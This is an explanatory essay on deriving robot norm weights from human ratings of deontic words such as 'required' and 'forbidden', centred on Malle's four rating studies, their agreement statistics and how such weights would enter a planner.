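# Using human ratings of deontic strength to set norm weights in robots

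## What a norm weight does and why human ratings might supply it

Robots that work among people have to follow social and moral norms, and sometimes they cannot follow all of them at once. Suppose a household robot sees its owner walking barefoot near broken glass while talking on the phone. Interrupting a phone call is rude, but letting someone step on broken glass is much worse, and most people would immediately shout a warning. A robot that has only a list of the norms that apply cannot decide what to do, because either choice breaks one of them. It also needs to know how strong each norm is.

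One line of research tries to get that information by asking people to rate how strongly a community demands or forbids various actions. Engineers then turn the ratings into *norm weights*, numbers that set how much breaking a particular norm counts against a robot's plan. Much of the work on ratings comes from the psychologist Bertram Malle and his group at Brown University, and much of the work on planning from Matthias Scheutz's group at Tufts University.

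### What counts as a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that others do too. This demand separates norms from habits and tastes. Many people put milk in their coffee, but nobody insists that others do, so it is a preference, whereas queueing for the coffee is a norm. Norms also differ from values such as honesty, because people can live up to a value in many ways, while a norm specifies a particular action in a particular context.

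Norms are traditionally divided into prescriptions (what one should do), permissions (what one may do), and prohibitions (what one must not do). The robot in the kitchen faces a prohibition against interrupting phone calls and a prescription to warn people of danger. Prohibitions are awkward for a planner because they are endless, and obeying all of them still doesn't determine what the robot should do next.

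Malle and colleagues write a norm as a tuple, an ordered list of five items:

N = (S, C, A, D_f, P)

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D is the deontic operator ("deontic" means relating to duty), which makes the action prescribed, permitted or prohibited. The subscript f is the operator's force, or how strongly people demand that others comply. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually complies. For the phone norm, S might be the household, C someone being on the phone and A interrupting them, with invented values of −0.3 (mild) for D_f and 0.9 (high) for P. D_f is negative because the norm is a prohibition. Malle and colleagues take up a suggestion that D_f run from −1 for the strongest prohibitions, through 0 for permissions, to +1 for the strongest prescriptions.

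"Norm strength" is a plainer name for D_f. Strength is a fact about a community, which researchers try to measure with ratings, whereas a norm weight is a setting inside a robot. Converting strength into a weight takes some work. A year earlier, *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) had put the operator on a scale from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed). A planner that used those values as weights would give the strictest prohibitions a weight of 0, so breaking them would carry no penalty. The penalty should depend on the distance from 0.5. Whether a norm falls above or below 0.5 determines only whether the violation is doing the action or leaving it undone.

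The context slot also matters because many norms are specific to one scene. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of everyday scenes, such as a library and a restaurant, and asked them to type what one is supposed to do there, or what one is not allowed to do. The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 came up for only one scene, as did 37 of the 80 prohibitions. So a robot can't use a single weight for "be quiet". It needs one for being quiet in a library and another, perhaps zero, for being quiet in a kitchen with glass on the floor.

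### Strength, prevalence and uncertainty

The number of people who follow a norm is an imperfect guide to its strength, although the two usually go together. In their 2019 paper, Malle and colleagues were willing to assume, as a first approximation, that demand is a linear function of prevalence and of other factors such as the severity of the consequences. They offered no data for this and noted that the exact relationship is unknown. They also described two cases in which prevalence and demand differ. While a community's norms are changing, people may go on strongly demanding something that fewer and fewer of them do, and a robot that took its weights from prevalence would then be too lax. Nearly everyone may also follow a rather weak norm simply because it benefits them, and the robot would then be too rigid.

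The robot's uncertainty about a norm is separate from the norm's strictness, which doesn't depend on whether the robot has asked three people or three thousand. The 2019 paper mentions a proposal that conflated uncertainty with prevalence by treating prevalence as a confidence interval around the estimated strength. Under that proposal, a norm that half the community flouts would look just like a norm the robot has barely learned about. Asking more people reduces the robot's uncertainty without making the community follow the norm more often. The 2020 tuple keeps the two separate by giving prevalence its own slot, and the robot may hold both D_f and P as ranges [a, b] instead of single values, possibly using Dempster-Shafer theory, a method for reasoning with ranges of belief.

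Prevalence is harder to measure than to define. In their experiments, Malle and colleagues measured a norm's prevalence by the proportion of people who said it applied to a scene. This proportion measures agreement about the norm. The researchers did not observe whether people followed it, for example by being quiet in libraries.

### Norms without degrees, and some early exceptions

Most formal work on norms does not represent how strong a norm is. Standard deontic logic, as Schmitt (2025) sets it out, has three main operators: obligatory (O), permitted (P) and forbidden (F). The last two are defined in terms of O, so an action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if not doing it is not obligatory. These operators cannot express that one obligation outranks another.

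This becomes a serious problem when two norms conflict. *Introducing Grades in Deontic Logics* (Dellunde and Godo, 2008) gives the example of a company whose premium customers are entitled to a discount, while customers who place special orders must not get one. John is a premium customer who has placed a special order. In standard deontic logic, the company's policy and the facts about John yield a contradiction, from which anything follows. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2018) lists this kind of "normative explosion" among the failings of existing logical approaches, along with their usual assumption of a world without chance.

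Dellunde and Godo trace the idea that obligations come in degrees back to the moral philosopher W. D. Ross. To resolve conflicts, they give each norm a degree of priority between 0 and 1. Say the discount rule has degree r1 and the special-order rule a higher degree r2. The contradiction then arises only at level r1. Conclusions provable above that level still hold, so the special-order rule survives and John gets no discount. Only the order of the degrees matters, so 0.2 and 0.3 would settle John's case exactly as 0.2 and 0.9 would. They also built a second logic for the probability that people comply with a norm, which separates importance from compliance much as the later tuple does.

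Malle (2020), in *Graded Representations of Norm Strength*, found only a few exceptions to the all-or-nothing treatment of norms, and names two. One is *Towards a Logic of Graded Normativity and Norm Adherence* (Nickles, 2007), which describes software agents that hold expectations about each other's behaviour, some of them predictions and some of them demands. Its "soft norms" weaken automatically when behaviour contradicts them. That may suit an open network of programs, but it would be a doubtful rule for a household robot, because people can still care about a norm they often break.

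The other exception is *Norm internalization in artificial societies* (Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte, 2010). Its simulated agents give each norm a salience between 0 and 1, which they can use to choose between conflicting norms. An agent updates the salience from what it does and sees. Its own cooperation counts for 0.99, each cooperating neighbour for 0.33, each neighbour who defects and goes unpunished for −0.66, and each punishment that comes with an explicit reminder of the norm for 0.99. Andrighetto and colleagues collected no human ratings; they based these figures on their reading of earlier research and defended them as intuitive. Salience therefore combines how many agents comply with how strongly they enforce the norm, which the tuple keeps separate.

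Norm conflicts can also be resolved without numbers. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) present a defeasible deontic calculus, a logic in which a rule can give way to an exception, and prove that it resolves norm conflicts. Still, ordinary people seem to judge by degrees. In several studies with 479 participants in total, García Olier and co-authors found that how much people see someone as the cause of an outcome depends on the strength of the norm that person broke. This held whether "strong" meant strict, explicit or heavily punished.

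### From weights to a decision

A robot needs a planner to act on norm weights, and the planner usually starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP lists the states the world can be in, the available actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each such change. The planner then computes a policy, a choice of action for every state, that gives the highest expected total reward over time, after subtracting penalties.

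A plain MDP robot maximizes only the rewards for its own task, and Malle and colleagues call it "the ultimate rationally selfish agent". To make it follow norms, they propose penalizing it for violations. A plan's violation cost is the total penalty for the norms it breaks. In the simplest version, this is the sum of each norm's weight times the probability that the plan will break that norm.

In the kitchen, the robot can either shout or not. We give the phone norm a weight of 2 and the norm against letting people get hurt a weight of 9. We assume that a shout always keeps the owner from stepping on the glass, and that without one the owner has a 50% chance of stepping on it.

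- Shouting breaks the phone norm for certain and the injury norm never, so it costs 2 × 1 + 9 × 0 = 2.
- Keeping quiet spares the phone call but risks the injury, so it costs 2 × 0 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.5.

The robot shouts, as it would whenever the chance of injury is greater than 2/9, or about 22%. If the glass were at the far end of the room and the risk were only 5%, it would let the owner finish the call.

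Malle and colleagues would penalize the robot for violating norms but not reward it for complying, since otherwise it could accumulate unlimited credit for things like not crashing into furniture. They would also turn the robot's ordinary goals into norms. For example, "be efficient" might become a mild prescription with a strength of 0.3, so that saving time and being polite are measured on the same scale.

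### What kind of numbers the weights have to be

The example assumed that we can meaningfully multiply and divide 2 and 9, but ratings do not always produce numbers that allow this. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race, for example, don't show whether the runner-up was a second or a minute behind the winner. On an *interval* scale, differences also have meaning. The gap between 10 and 20 degrees Celsius is the same as the gap between 20 and 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero point is arbitrary. On a *ratio* scale, zero means none of the quantity, so ratios have meaning too, and a four-kilogram bag of flour is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram one.

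The robot's choice depended on the ratio of the two weights. If we learn from the ratings only that the injury norm is stronger, weights of 5 and 6 fit as well as 2 and 9. But with 5 and 6 the robot shouts only if the risk is above 5/6, so at 50% it stays silent. Knowing the difference between the weights isn't enough either. Adding 10 to both of the original weights gives 12 and 19, which keeps the difference the same but raises the threshold to 63%, so at 50% the robot again lets the owner walk into the glass. Only multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves the threshold unchanged. A planner that weighs a certain small violation against a probable large one therefore needs something close to a ratio scale, or at least a well-justified zero. A system that always sacrifices the weaker norm, whatever the odds, would need only the order of the weights.

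### Why ask people, and how far the work has got

*Norms (2025)*, a handbook chapter on moral psychology, uses "norm inference" to mean how people learn which norms apply in a setting and how strong they are. A robot could try to do the same by watching people's behaviour. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains*, from the Tufts group, describes a program that searches for norms that the observed behaviour violates less than random behaviour would. In several simple domains, the program recovered norms that explained the observed behaviour.

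But Malle and colleagues argued in 2019 that observation leaves large gaps, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey a prohibition. Disapproval does reveal a norm's strength, but it is rarest in well-behaved communities, where one would most like a robot to learn. Praise for merely doing what a norm requires is rarer still, and a robot can't be allowed to learn by trial and error how much people mind being hurt. With ratings, people can be asked directly how strong a demand is, even if nobody has ever violated it. Parents and colleagues already give similar information when they teach a norm, often saying whether something is "suggested" or "required". However, a rating is only a statement about a norm, and its link to what people would want a robot to do needs testing.

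Getting from ratings to tested weights takes seven steps, which researchers have taken to very different extents.

1. Order the deontic words by strength. Malle has done this for English, in four studies.
2. Collect the norms of each context and rate them. The collecting has begun with the picture experiments, which *Cognitive properties of norm representations* (2021) later reported. Using the graded words to sort those norms by strength was still a proposal in 2020.
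3. Choose the raters. Malle and colleagues want a robot's teachers to come from the community where it will work. For their own first study they recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.
4. Check what arithmetic the ratings allow. Malle left open whether his averages form an ordinal or an interval scale.
5. Convert the ratings into costs. Kasenberg and Scheutz have a planner that handles norm conflicts in a simulated vacuum-cleaning task, while Malle and colleagues only sketch how measured strengths would enter one.
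6. Correct the weights. Malle and colleagues propose a "norm-learning game", in which the robot suggests a plan and people tell it, for instance, that some other action matters more.
7. Compare the weights with people's moral judgments. Malle predicts that the strength of a norm will tell us how bad or wrong people find it to break, but his four studies did not test this. As for the robot model as a whole, Malle and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a full test was "yet to come".

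## Building a scale of deontic words

Malle built his scale from deontic words, such as "recommended" and "mandatory", which people use to teach each other norms. He reasoned that if members of a community share a sense of norm strength, they should agree on which of these words are stronger. Psychologists had already studied people's words to learn how they think about time, causality and personality. The closest precedent was research on expressions of probability such as "likely", which researchers can compare with actual numbers. Norm strength has no such outside standard. "Forbidden" is stronger than "frowned upon" only because speakers share that understanding, so most of the evidence for a scale has to come from their agreement.

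### Four studies of ranking and rating

Malle ran four studies in English, all with people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. For Study 1, he searched dictionaries and thesauruses for adjectives that can describe an action, so he included "required" but not "must". He found 20 words for prescriptions and 19 for prohibitions, then added a few milder words, such as "optional" and "perfectly okay", bringing each list to 23.

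Each of the 120 participants worked on one list. As examples of the two extremes, the instructions described sitting in the back of a movie theater as neither prescribed nor prohibited, feeding your infant as very strongly prescribed, and killing someone out of hatred as very strongly prohibited. Participants then dragged the words into order from strongest to weakest, and could set aside any word they didn't know. Malle excluded 11 empty records and 15 participants who had left out six or more words, which left 94.

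Most of the resulting order is what an English speaker would expect. The prohibitions ran from "frowned upon" and "discouraged" through "inappropriate" and "unacceptable" to "forbidden" and "illegal". Among the prescriptions, "compulsory" unexpectedly came out just above "expected" and ten places below "mandatory", although "compulsory" and "mandatory" mean nearly the same thing. Malle dropped "compulsory" from the later studies because people's rankings of it varied unusually widely.

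Ranking forces people to put one word above another even if they think the two are equal, so in Study 2 Malle asked for ratings from 1 to 10 instead. He also removed words that are rare in speech and split the rest into two shorter lists for prescriptions and two for prohibitions. After he excluded seven people who gave every word the same rating, 393 remained.

The strongest words had bunched together at the top of the 10-point scale, so Study 3 used a scale from 1 to 11. It also revised the question, asking its 202 participants to imagine joining a new community and learning its norms. They then rated how strongly the community wants its members to do something that is, say, "required", or not to do something that is "forbidden". This wording fits the idea of norm strength as a demand that people make of each other better than the earlier instructions did. The participants also judged seven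 permission words on a short scale, where −1 meant slightly discouraged, 0 neither, and +1 slightly encouraged.

In Study 4, each participant ranked eight words and then rated them from 1 ("A little bit") to 11 ("Extremely"). Malle recruited 201 people and kept 190, excluding three who barely varied their ratings and eight who marked at least four of the words as unknown.

### How closely people agreed

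Malle measured rater agreement in two ways. One was to correlate each person's answers with the group average and then take the mean of these correlations. A person whose answers rise and fall exactly with the group's has a correlation of 1, and a person who tends to reverse the group's order has a negative one. The other measure was an intraclass correlation known as ICC(2,1), which is the share of all the variation in the answers that comes from differences between the words:

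ICC(2,1) = V_words / (V_words + V_raters + V_rest)

V_words is the variance between words. V_raters is the variance that arises because some people rate everything higher than others do, and V_rest is the remaining variance, such as disagreement about a particular word. Suppose one person rates three words 2, 5 and 8, and another rates them 5, 8 and 11. Their ratings correlate perfectly, but the ICC is only 0.67 because the second person rates every word three points higher. The ICC measures how closely one randomly chosen person's ratings match another's. This is a harder test than comparing a person with the group average, because individual differences largely cancel out in the average.

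In each study, Malle calculated agreement for everyone and then again without the people who had a negative correlation with the group.

| Study and words | Correlation with group: everyone | After dropping | ICC(2,1): everyone | After dropping | People dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, prescriptions | .60 | .69 | .37 | .48 | 4 (9%) |
| 1, prohibitions | .76 | .88 | .59 | .79 | 5 (11%) |
| 2, prescriptions | .75 | .80 | .54 | .59 | 10 of 197 |
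| 2, prohibitions | .75 | .87 | .60 | .78 | 13 of 192 |
| 3, prescriptions | .57 | .73 | .35 | .50 | 15 of 101 |
| 3, prohibitions | .68 | .71 | .48 | .51 | 3 of 95 |
| 3, permissions | .51 | .63 | .26 | .38 | 22 of 186 |
| 4, both sides, ranks and ratings | .74 to .83 | higher, no figures given | .54 to .69 | higher, no figures given | 8 of 190 |

The group correlations are higher than the ICCs but add little independent support. In most rows the correlation is close to the square root of the ICC (for example, the square root of .54 is .73), as we would expect if people share an order and depart from it mostly at random.

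Dropping people whose ratings correlate negatively with the group's removes them for disagreeing, so agreement is almost bound to rise. The rule makes sense if those people read the scale upside down or clicked carelessly. Malle found that the order of the words in Study 1 was much the same with or without them. He dropped the largest share of raters, 15%, from the prescriptions in Study 3, where the ICC rose from .35 to .50. The ICC rose most for the prohibitions in Study 1, from .59 to .79, after he dropped only five people.

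To judge whether such figures are high, Malle compared Study 1 with earlier data in which people had rated how good or bad various behaviours were. The group correlation was .68 and the ICC .46 for good behaviours, and .72 and .51 for bad ones. Agreement on the prohibition words was higher than this even with every rater included, while agreement on the prescription words matched it only after Malle dropped four people. At least in that first study, speakers seem to agree more about the relative strength of prohibitions than of prescriptions.

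Study 1 and Study 2 used different people and different tasks, yet the average ranks and average ratings of the words they shared correlated at .98 for both prescriptions and prohibitions. The order is therefore unlikely to be a product of the word-dragging task. However, the correlation compares averages over lists that run from "optional" to "mandatory", and people would find it hard to disagree about the ends of such a list. Words close together on the list could easily swap places between the studies even with a correlation of .98.

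The other check tested whether a word's rating depends on the words around it. In Study 2, five words on each side appeared in both lists, so different people rated them among different words. The ratings of these shared words differed by only 0.09 on average between the lists. This is reassuring, but the test was mild, because Malle had built the two lists to match and each covered the whole range. If people saw "frowned upon" only among gentle words like "discouraged" and "unwelcome", they might well rate it higher.

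### The ten words Malle kept

For the final scale, Malle kept words whose means had 95% confidence intervals (the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) that did not overlap. In Study 4, the intervals had to be separate for both the rankings and the ratings. The table shows the ratings, with the permission words from Study 3 in the middle.

| Word | Mean | 95% interval | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
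| required | 10.30 | 10.09 to 10.51 | 1 to 11, prescription |
| expected | 8.87 | 8.56 to 9.18 | 1 to 11, prescription |
| called for | 7.31 | 6.89 to 7.73 | 1 to 11, prescription |
| encouraged | 6.31 | 5.88 to 6.74 | 1 to 11, prescription |
| suggested | 5.36 | 4.93 to 5.79 | 1 to 11, prescription |
| permitted | 0.41 | 0.30 to 0.51 | −1 to +1, permission |
| discretionary | −0.05 | −0.14 to 0.04 | −1 to +1, permission |
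| tolerated | −0.25 | −0.37 to −0.12 | −1 to +1, permission |
| frowned upon | 4.25 | 3.94 to 5.08 | 1 to 11, prohibition |
| objectionable | 5.89 | 5.48 to 6.30 | 1 to 11, prohibition |
| unacceptable | 7.31 | 6.84 to 7.78 | 1 to 11, prohibition |
| barred | 9.47 | 9.08 to 9.86 | 1 to 11, prohibition |
| forbidden | 10.58 | 10.40 to 10.76 | 1 to 11, prohibition |

The entry for "frowned upon" probably contains a misprint. The mean should be at the centre of an interval of this kind, but the mean is given as 4.25 and the centre is 4.51. If the mean and the lower limit are right, the upper limit should be 4.56, not 5.08. The mistake doesn't affect the order, since even 5.08 is below the interval for "objectionable", but anyone who uses the mean could be off by about a quarter of a point. The description of Study 4 also lists "unacceptable" twice among its eight prohibition words, so one of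 the eight is unknown. Anyone repeating the study would need to ask Malle which word it was.

"Called for" and "unacceptable" both have a mean of 7.31, but this doesn't make the two norms equally strong. Different people rated the two terms, and they answered different questions, one about how strongly a community wants something done and the other about how strongly it tries to deter it. Nobody in the four studies compared a prescription with a prohibition, and the kitchen robot would need that comparison to weigh a duty to warn against a rule not to interrupt.

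The scale also has few words at the weak end. Even "suggested" scores 5.36, near the middle of the 11-point range. Malle tried "approved" and "undesirable" as candidates for the lower ranges, but neither made the final list. English may have few adjectives for very slight demands, or people may assume the community cares a fair amount whenever they hear a word that expresses a demand.

The selection rule is stricter about averages than an ordinary 5% significance test. If two independent means have equal standard errors, their intervals stop overlapping only when the means are at least 3.92 standard errors apart, while the test needs only 2.77. But the intervals show how precisely Malle knows the average, and individuals can differ much more widely. Four times as many raters would halve the intervals' width, and some of the words Malle left out would then probably qualify. So the five levels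 on each side reflect how many words samples of this size could separate, not how many grades people have in mind.

Seven of the ten words had already passed the same test in Study 3, so they are somewhat less likely to have been selected by luck. The other three are "suggested", "expected" and "objectionable". "Essential" and "inappropriate" also passed in Study 3 but are not on the final scale.

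Participants also rated "forbidden" and "barred" higher in Study 4 than in Study 3, which the final table doesn't show. On the same scale from 1 to 11, the interval for "forbidden" rose from 8.57–9.47 to 10.40–10.76, and the interval for "barred" rose from 7.64–8.52 to 9.08–9.86. Both words gained about a point and a half but kept their order. Participants in Study 4 saw fewer words and had just ranked them, and either change could have pushed the strongest words towards the top. Malle's statement that ratings stay very similar whatever the surrounding words fits the matched lists of Study 2, but not this comparison. The shift suggests that a robot's designer should be wary of copying the means into a planner.

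### A mental scale or an obedient ordering

Malle wanted evidence that people have a representation of norm strength behind the ten words, and his main argument is that the words are interchangeable. He initially left open whether each grade of strength belonged to one word or to a cluster of words. In Study 2, he found three pairs of prescription words and three pairs of prohibition words that people rated alike within each pair but differently from pair to pair. For example, "unacceptable" and "disallowed" could replace each other. Across the studies, several different sets of words could make up a scale, and each time four or five levels emerged. Malle argued that if the level stays the same when the word changes, people must be representing the level and not merely the word.

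The argument has some force, but we would also expect to find interchangeable words at a given level because near-synonyms have nearly the same strength. Also, Malle's pair "called for" and "expected" were statistically indistinguishable in Study 2, but in Study 4 they were on separate levels, 1.56 points apart. Perhaps the new question about a community's demands brought out a difference between them, or ranking the words first led people to spread out their ratings.

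A sceptic could go further and say that people ordered the words only because the task told them to, since anyone given 23 words and a box marked from weakest to strongest will produce an order. Malle anticipated this objection and replied that people would have no reason to produce the *same* order if the words were mere synonyms. This answers the crudest version of the objection, because the agreement in the table is far too high for people who are arranging words arbitrarily.

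Agreement among participants doesn't show that they were all ordering the words by norm strength, since any other feature they noticed in common would also produce agreement. For example, they may have been responding to how official each word sounds. The top prohibitions in Study 1 were "illegal", "forbidden", "outlawed" and "prohibited", while "a no-no" and "frowned upon" were near the bottom. Official language often goes with strict norms, but not always. Parking on the wrong side of the street is illegal and betraying a friend usually isn't, yet most people would mind the betrayal more. Studies 3 and 4 reduce this worry because participants were asked explicitly what the community wants, though they still rated words without any action attached.

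A similar argument in moral philosophy holds that right and wrong themselves come in degrees because competent speakers persistently talk as if they do. This is a different kind of degree, since an act can be partly right and partly wrong without any one norm being stronger than another. The argument also faces the same difficulty about method, because people call acts "a bit right and a bit wrong" much more often when a questionnaire offers that answer than when they have to write their own.

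### Judging words without being asked to order them

A better test would use a task in which nobody has to compare the words. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, ran a test close to this ten years before Malle. They gave 740 people 15 short stories about questionable behaviour, and each person judged all of them with the same adjective, either "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy". For half of the participants, "morally" came before the adjective. Participants rated how far they agreed that the description fitted the act, on a scale from 1 to 9.

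If "forbidden" is a stronger word than "inappropriate", people should be less willing to apply it. They were only slightly less willing, with average agreement of 5.59 for "forbidden" and 5.80 for "inappropriate" (standard errors of 0.08). In Malle's Study 3, the same two words were about three and a half points apart. O'Hara and colleagues concluded that wording makes so little difference that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words.

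That conclusion contradicts Malle's less than it may seem to. Agreement with "this was forbidden" measures whether an act is bad enough for the word to apply, and a serious offence is bad enough for both "forbidden" and "inappropriate". Agreement should therefore differ between the two words mainly for minor offences, which may be inappropriate without being forbidden. The results roughly fit this prediction. For two stories about disgusting eating habits, agreement averaged 4.10 for "inappropriate" and 3.41 for "forbidden". For the stories about harm, deceit and moral luck, O'Hara and colleagues found no reliable effect of the adjective. The pattern fits a graded vocabulary, but it also fits the simpler idea that people reserve "forbidden" for things that some formal rule covers.

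Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, tested the influence of formal rules. They had 660 people judge dilemmas in which someone commits a smaller wrong to prevent a larger one. Each person saw three versions of the same dilemma: one in which the act was legal, one in which it carried four years in jail, and one that didn't mention the law. Participants judged each version in six ways, including how wrong, blameworthy, unacceptable and impermissible the act was.

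Illegality made every judgment harsher, but it affected "impermissible" most, accounting for 3.1% of the variance in those judgments and between 1.5% and 1.8% in the others. These effects are small, and the difference between the words disappeared when Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal analysed the data by dilemma instead of by participant. Still, the result is some evidence that a deontic word conveys where a norm comes from as well as how strong it is. If so, a word like "barred" might lead a robot to overestimate how much people care about a petty regulation.

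In *“Must” people reason logically with “permission” in daily situations?*, Wong, Yang and colleagues (2024) at KU Leuven showed 150 native English speakers drawings of eight students, with anywhere from none to all eight wearing a red tie. Each drawing followed a sentence such as "Students must wear a red tie" or "Students wearing a red tie is preferable", and participants rated how well the sentence described the picture. Ratings for "obligatory" rose with the number of ties. Ratings for "permitted" followed the same trend but were higher overall. Ratings for "preference" fell between those for obligation and permission, and ratings for "impropriety" fell between those for prohibition and exemption.

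So people put a middle grade in the middle without being asked to rank anything, which is probably the best evidence that the order exists outside Malle's task. But the pictures varied prevalence, or how many students complied, so the experiment shows which words fit a pattern of behaviour, not how much anyone would mind a missing tie. The result for "impropriety" is also shaky, because participants weren't confident that they understood the word, and their ratings of it hardly varied.

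Wong and colleagues also expected opposite words to mirror each other, so that "exempted" would fall with the number of ties just as "permitted" rises with it. None of the opposite pairs mirrored each other exactly, and "permitted" and "exempted" came least close. Malle's scale doesn't depend on this symmetry, because people rated each side separately. A planner would depend on it if it gave a prohibition the same number as its matching prescription, with only the sign changed.

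### The same word in different sentences

Malle's participants rated words on their own, and he says he doesn't know whether a word keeps its strength when it describes a particular act. An "unacceptable" harm may not always be worse than an "objectionable" one. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, provide some relevant data, although they were mainly interested in language models. They had people rate sentences with and without an added word such as "must" or "should" for how clearly they expressed an obligation, from 0 (none) to 5 (clear). Some of the sentences came from a collection about duties, and others were everyday statements that Park and colleagues took not to express obligations.

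Adding the deontic word raised the average human rating from 3.11 to 4.17 for the duty sentences and from 1.90 to 3.33 for the everyday ones. Deontic words evidently contribute some strength of their own, even when people rate whole sentences. The act also mattered, since the everyday sentences were still rated well below the duty sentences after both had received the word. People apparently combine the word and the act, so it is risky to infer a norm's strength from the word alone.

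GPT-4o, the 2024 OpenAI model that Park and colleagues tested alongside people, based its ratings almost entirely on the deontic word. Adding the word raised its ratings from 0.30 to 4.95 for the duty sentences and from 0.10 to 4.90 for the everyday ones. Park and colleagues also compared four modal expressions across several models. For the everyday sentences, the models found an obligation in 86% of cases with "must", 83% with "ought", 79% with "should" and 64% with "have to". Park and colleagues thought that these differences follow the strength of the words, but "have to" came last even though linguists usually count it as a strong modal alongside "must". A robot that used one of these models to read norm strength from instructions would mostly detect whether a deontic word was present.

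Malle's scale doesn't include modal verbs like these because he restricted it to adjectives, and linguists have reasons to treat verbs and adjectives separately. In *Modal Adjectives*, Van Linden (2012) studied adjectives such as "essential" and "appropriate" in large collections of text and used them to revise definitions of deontic meaning that were based mainly on verbs. We can't assume that "must" belongs beside "required" on the 11-point scale just because the two words seem close.

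Counting words in texts doesn't show how strong they are either. *The Deontic Gap* (Hart, Allred and colleagues, 2026) counted modal expressions in stories, answers to questions, student essays and other writing by people and by language models. The models used "should", "have to" and "had to" less often than people did, but in several kinds of text they used "must", "need to" and "cannot" at least as often. Hart and colleagues attribute this to register, arguing that "must" tends to sound formal or institutional in writing, while "have to" often points to a practical constraint. A speaker may therefore choose between the two to suit the setting or the listener while making the same demand. Word frequencies reflect such choices, so a program that learned its deontic vocabulary from text would need other evidence of each word's strength.

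### Other languages and specialised readers

There seems to be no published replication of Malle's ten-word scale by another group, and no version of it in another language. The nearest equivalents come from medicine, where developers of clinical guidelines need doctors to know how binding a recommendation is. In *Obligation of guideline recommendations*, Weberschock, Dreher and colleagues asked 136 German-speaking guideline developers to rate 13 German expressions from 0 to 100. The developers gave "muss" (must) and "darf nicht" (must not) similarly high ratings. They agreed much less about weaker expressions such as "soll" (shall) and "sollte" (should).

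Weberschock and colleagues compared these ratings with an earlier survey of people who use the guidelines. The two groups gave broadly similar answers, with some consistent differences. The developers rated "soll" 8.7 points higher than the users did, and "darf nicht" 5.8 points lower. A developer who writes "soll" may therefore intend a firmer instruction than the doctor understands. The developers also rated two of the five negative expressions as more binding than their positive counterparts, which is another reason not to assume that a prohibition is exactly as strong as the matching prescription.

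Weak expressions cause similar trouble in medicine. *Evidence-informed language*, an online survey of medical students and specialists in German-speaking countries, found that "strong" recommendations had a fairly consistent effect on how often people intended to use a treatment, while intentions varied widely with "weak" ones. There may be a similar pattern in Malle's data, where the intervals for "required" and "forbidden" are less than half as wide as those for "suggested" and "unacceptable". They are narrower partly because ratings close to 11 have little room to spread upwards. But if people are also less sure how strictly to take the milder words, a robot will have the least reliable information about the everyday courtesies that make up much of its work.

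Even fluent speakers of the same language can understand a word differently if they work in different professions. *Analysis of How the Term “Shall” Is Understood and Applied* (Toumi, Aballéa and colleagues, 2026) describes the confusion that "shall" has caused among readers of a European Union regulation on assessing health technologies. Lawyers traditionally use the word to impose a duty, whereas someone who says "I shall go to the market" is under no obligation to go. A hospital robot might hear "shall" from both a compliance officer and a patient, and it would need to know who was speaking before it could tell whether the word expressed a norm.

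## Rating specific norms in their contexts

To find out how strongly people want a hospital robot to be quiet in a patient's room, somebody has to ask them about that norm in that setting. The answer can't be inferred from the fact that "required" is stronger than "suggested". Malle and colleagues propose asking before the robot starts work, to build a *Starting Norm Base*, a collection of the norms that people apply in each of the robot's contexts, with a strength for each norm.

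The designers first settle which community the robot will join and what its role will be, since a nurse and a visitor in the same room face different norms. They then list the contexts. For a nurse-assistant robot, Malle and colleagues would start with a dozen or so broad ones, such as the hallway, the break room and a patient's room. Members of the community say which norms apply in each context and how strong each norm is. Every entry has the form

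N_k = C_i ↦ D_f(A_j)

which means that norm k gives action A_j the deontic force D_f in context C_i. The entries for one context make up its norm set. Most of the robot's actions have no entry in a given context, and the robot treats them as irrelevant there. Malle and colleagues would also consult nursing training materials, hospital manuals and the people involved. They don't expect the first collection to be complete, because users would go on correcting it.

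So far they have tried out the collecting but not the rating.

### Asking people which norms apply

The picture study mentioned earlier used eight public scenes: a beach, a cave, a boardroom, a library, a restaurant, a jogging path, a public restroom and a vegetable harvest. Each of the 80 participants saw four of them, with a sentence assigning a role, such as "You are a farm worker doing this". They had 60 seconds per scene to type either its prescriptions or prohibitions. Two assistants then grouped answers with the same meaning, such as "read" and "read a book".

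Participants typed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. Malle and colleagues measured consensus as the share of participants who typed the same norm. It averaged 77% for the most common prescription in a scene and fell quickly for less common ones. *Cognitive properties of norm representations* describes the study more fully and adds a group who typed permissions, bringing the total to 119 people. Across the ten most common norms of each type, consensus averaged 37% for prescriptions, 38% for permissions and 27% for prohibitions.

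Prescriptions were also more specific to their context, with 87.5% of the common ones coming up for only one scene, compared with 46% of the prohibitions. The later paper gives 48.8% for prohibitions, or 39 out of 80 instead of 37. This is probably right, because the 2020 paper reports that eight prohibitions appeared in two scenes, four in three, two in four and one in five. Those make up 41 of the 80 entries, which leaves 39. The eight scenes have little in common, so the percentages for prescriptions and prohibitions are both probably higher than they would be for eight rooms in one hospital.

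A replication with 120 people per norm type allowed 30 seconds per scene and asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed". People again produced fewer prohibitions and agreed on them less. The researchers also asked some people what came to mind when they saw each picture. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most common prescriptions matched one of the ten most common associations, so the original question seems to bring out norms rather than general associations.

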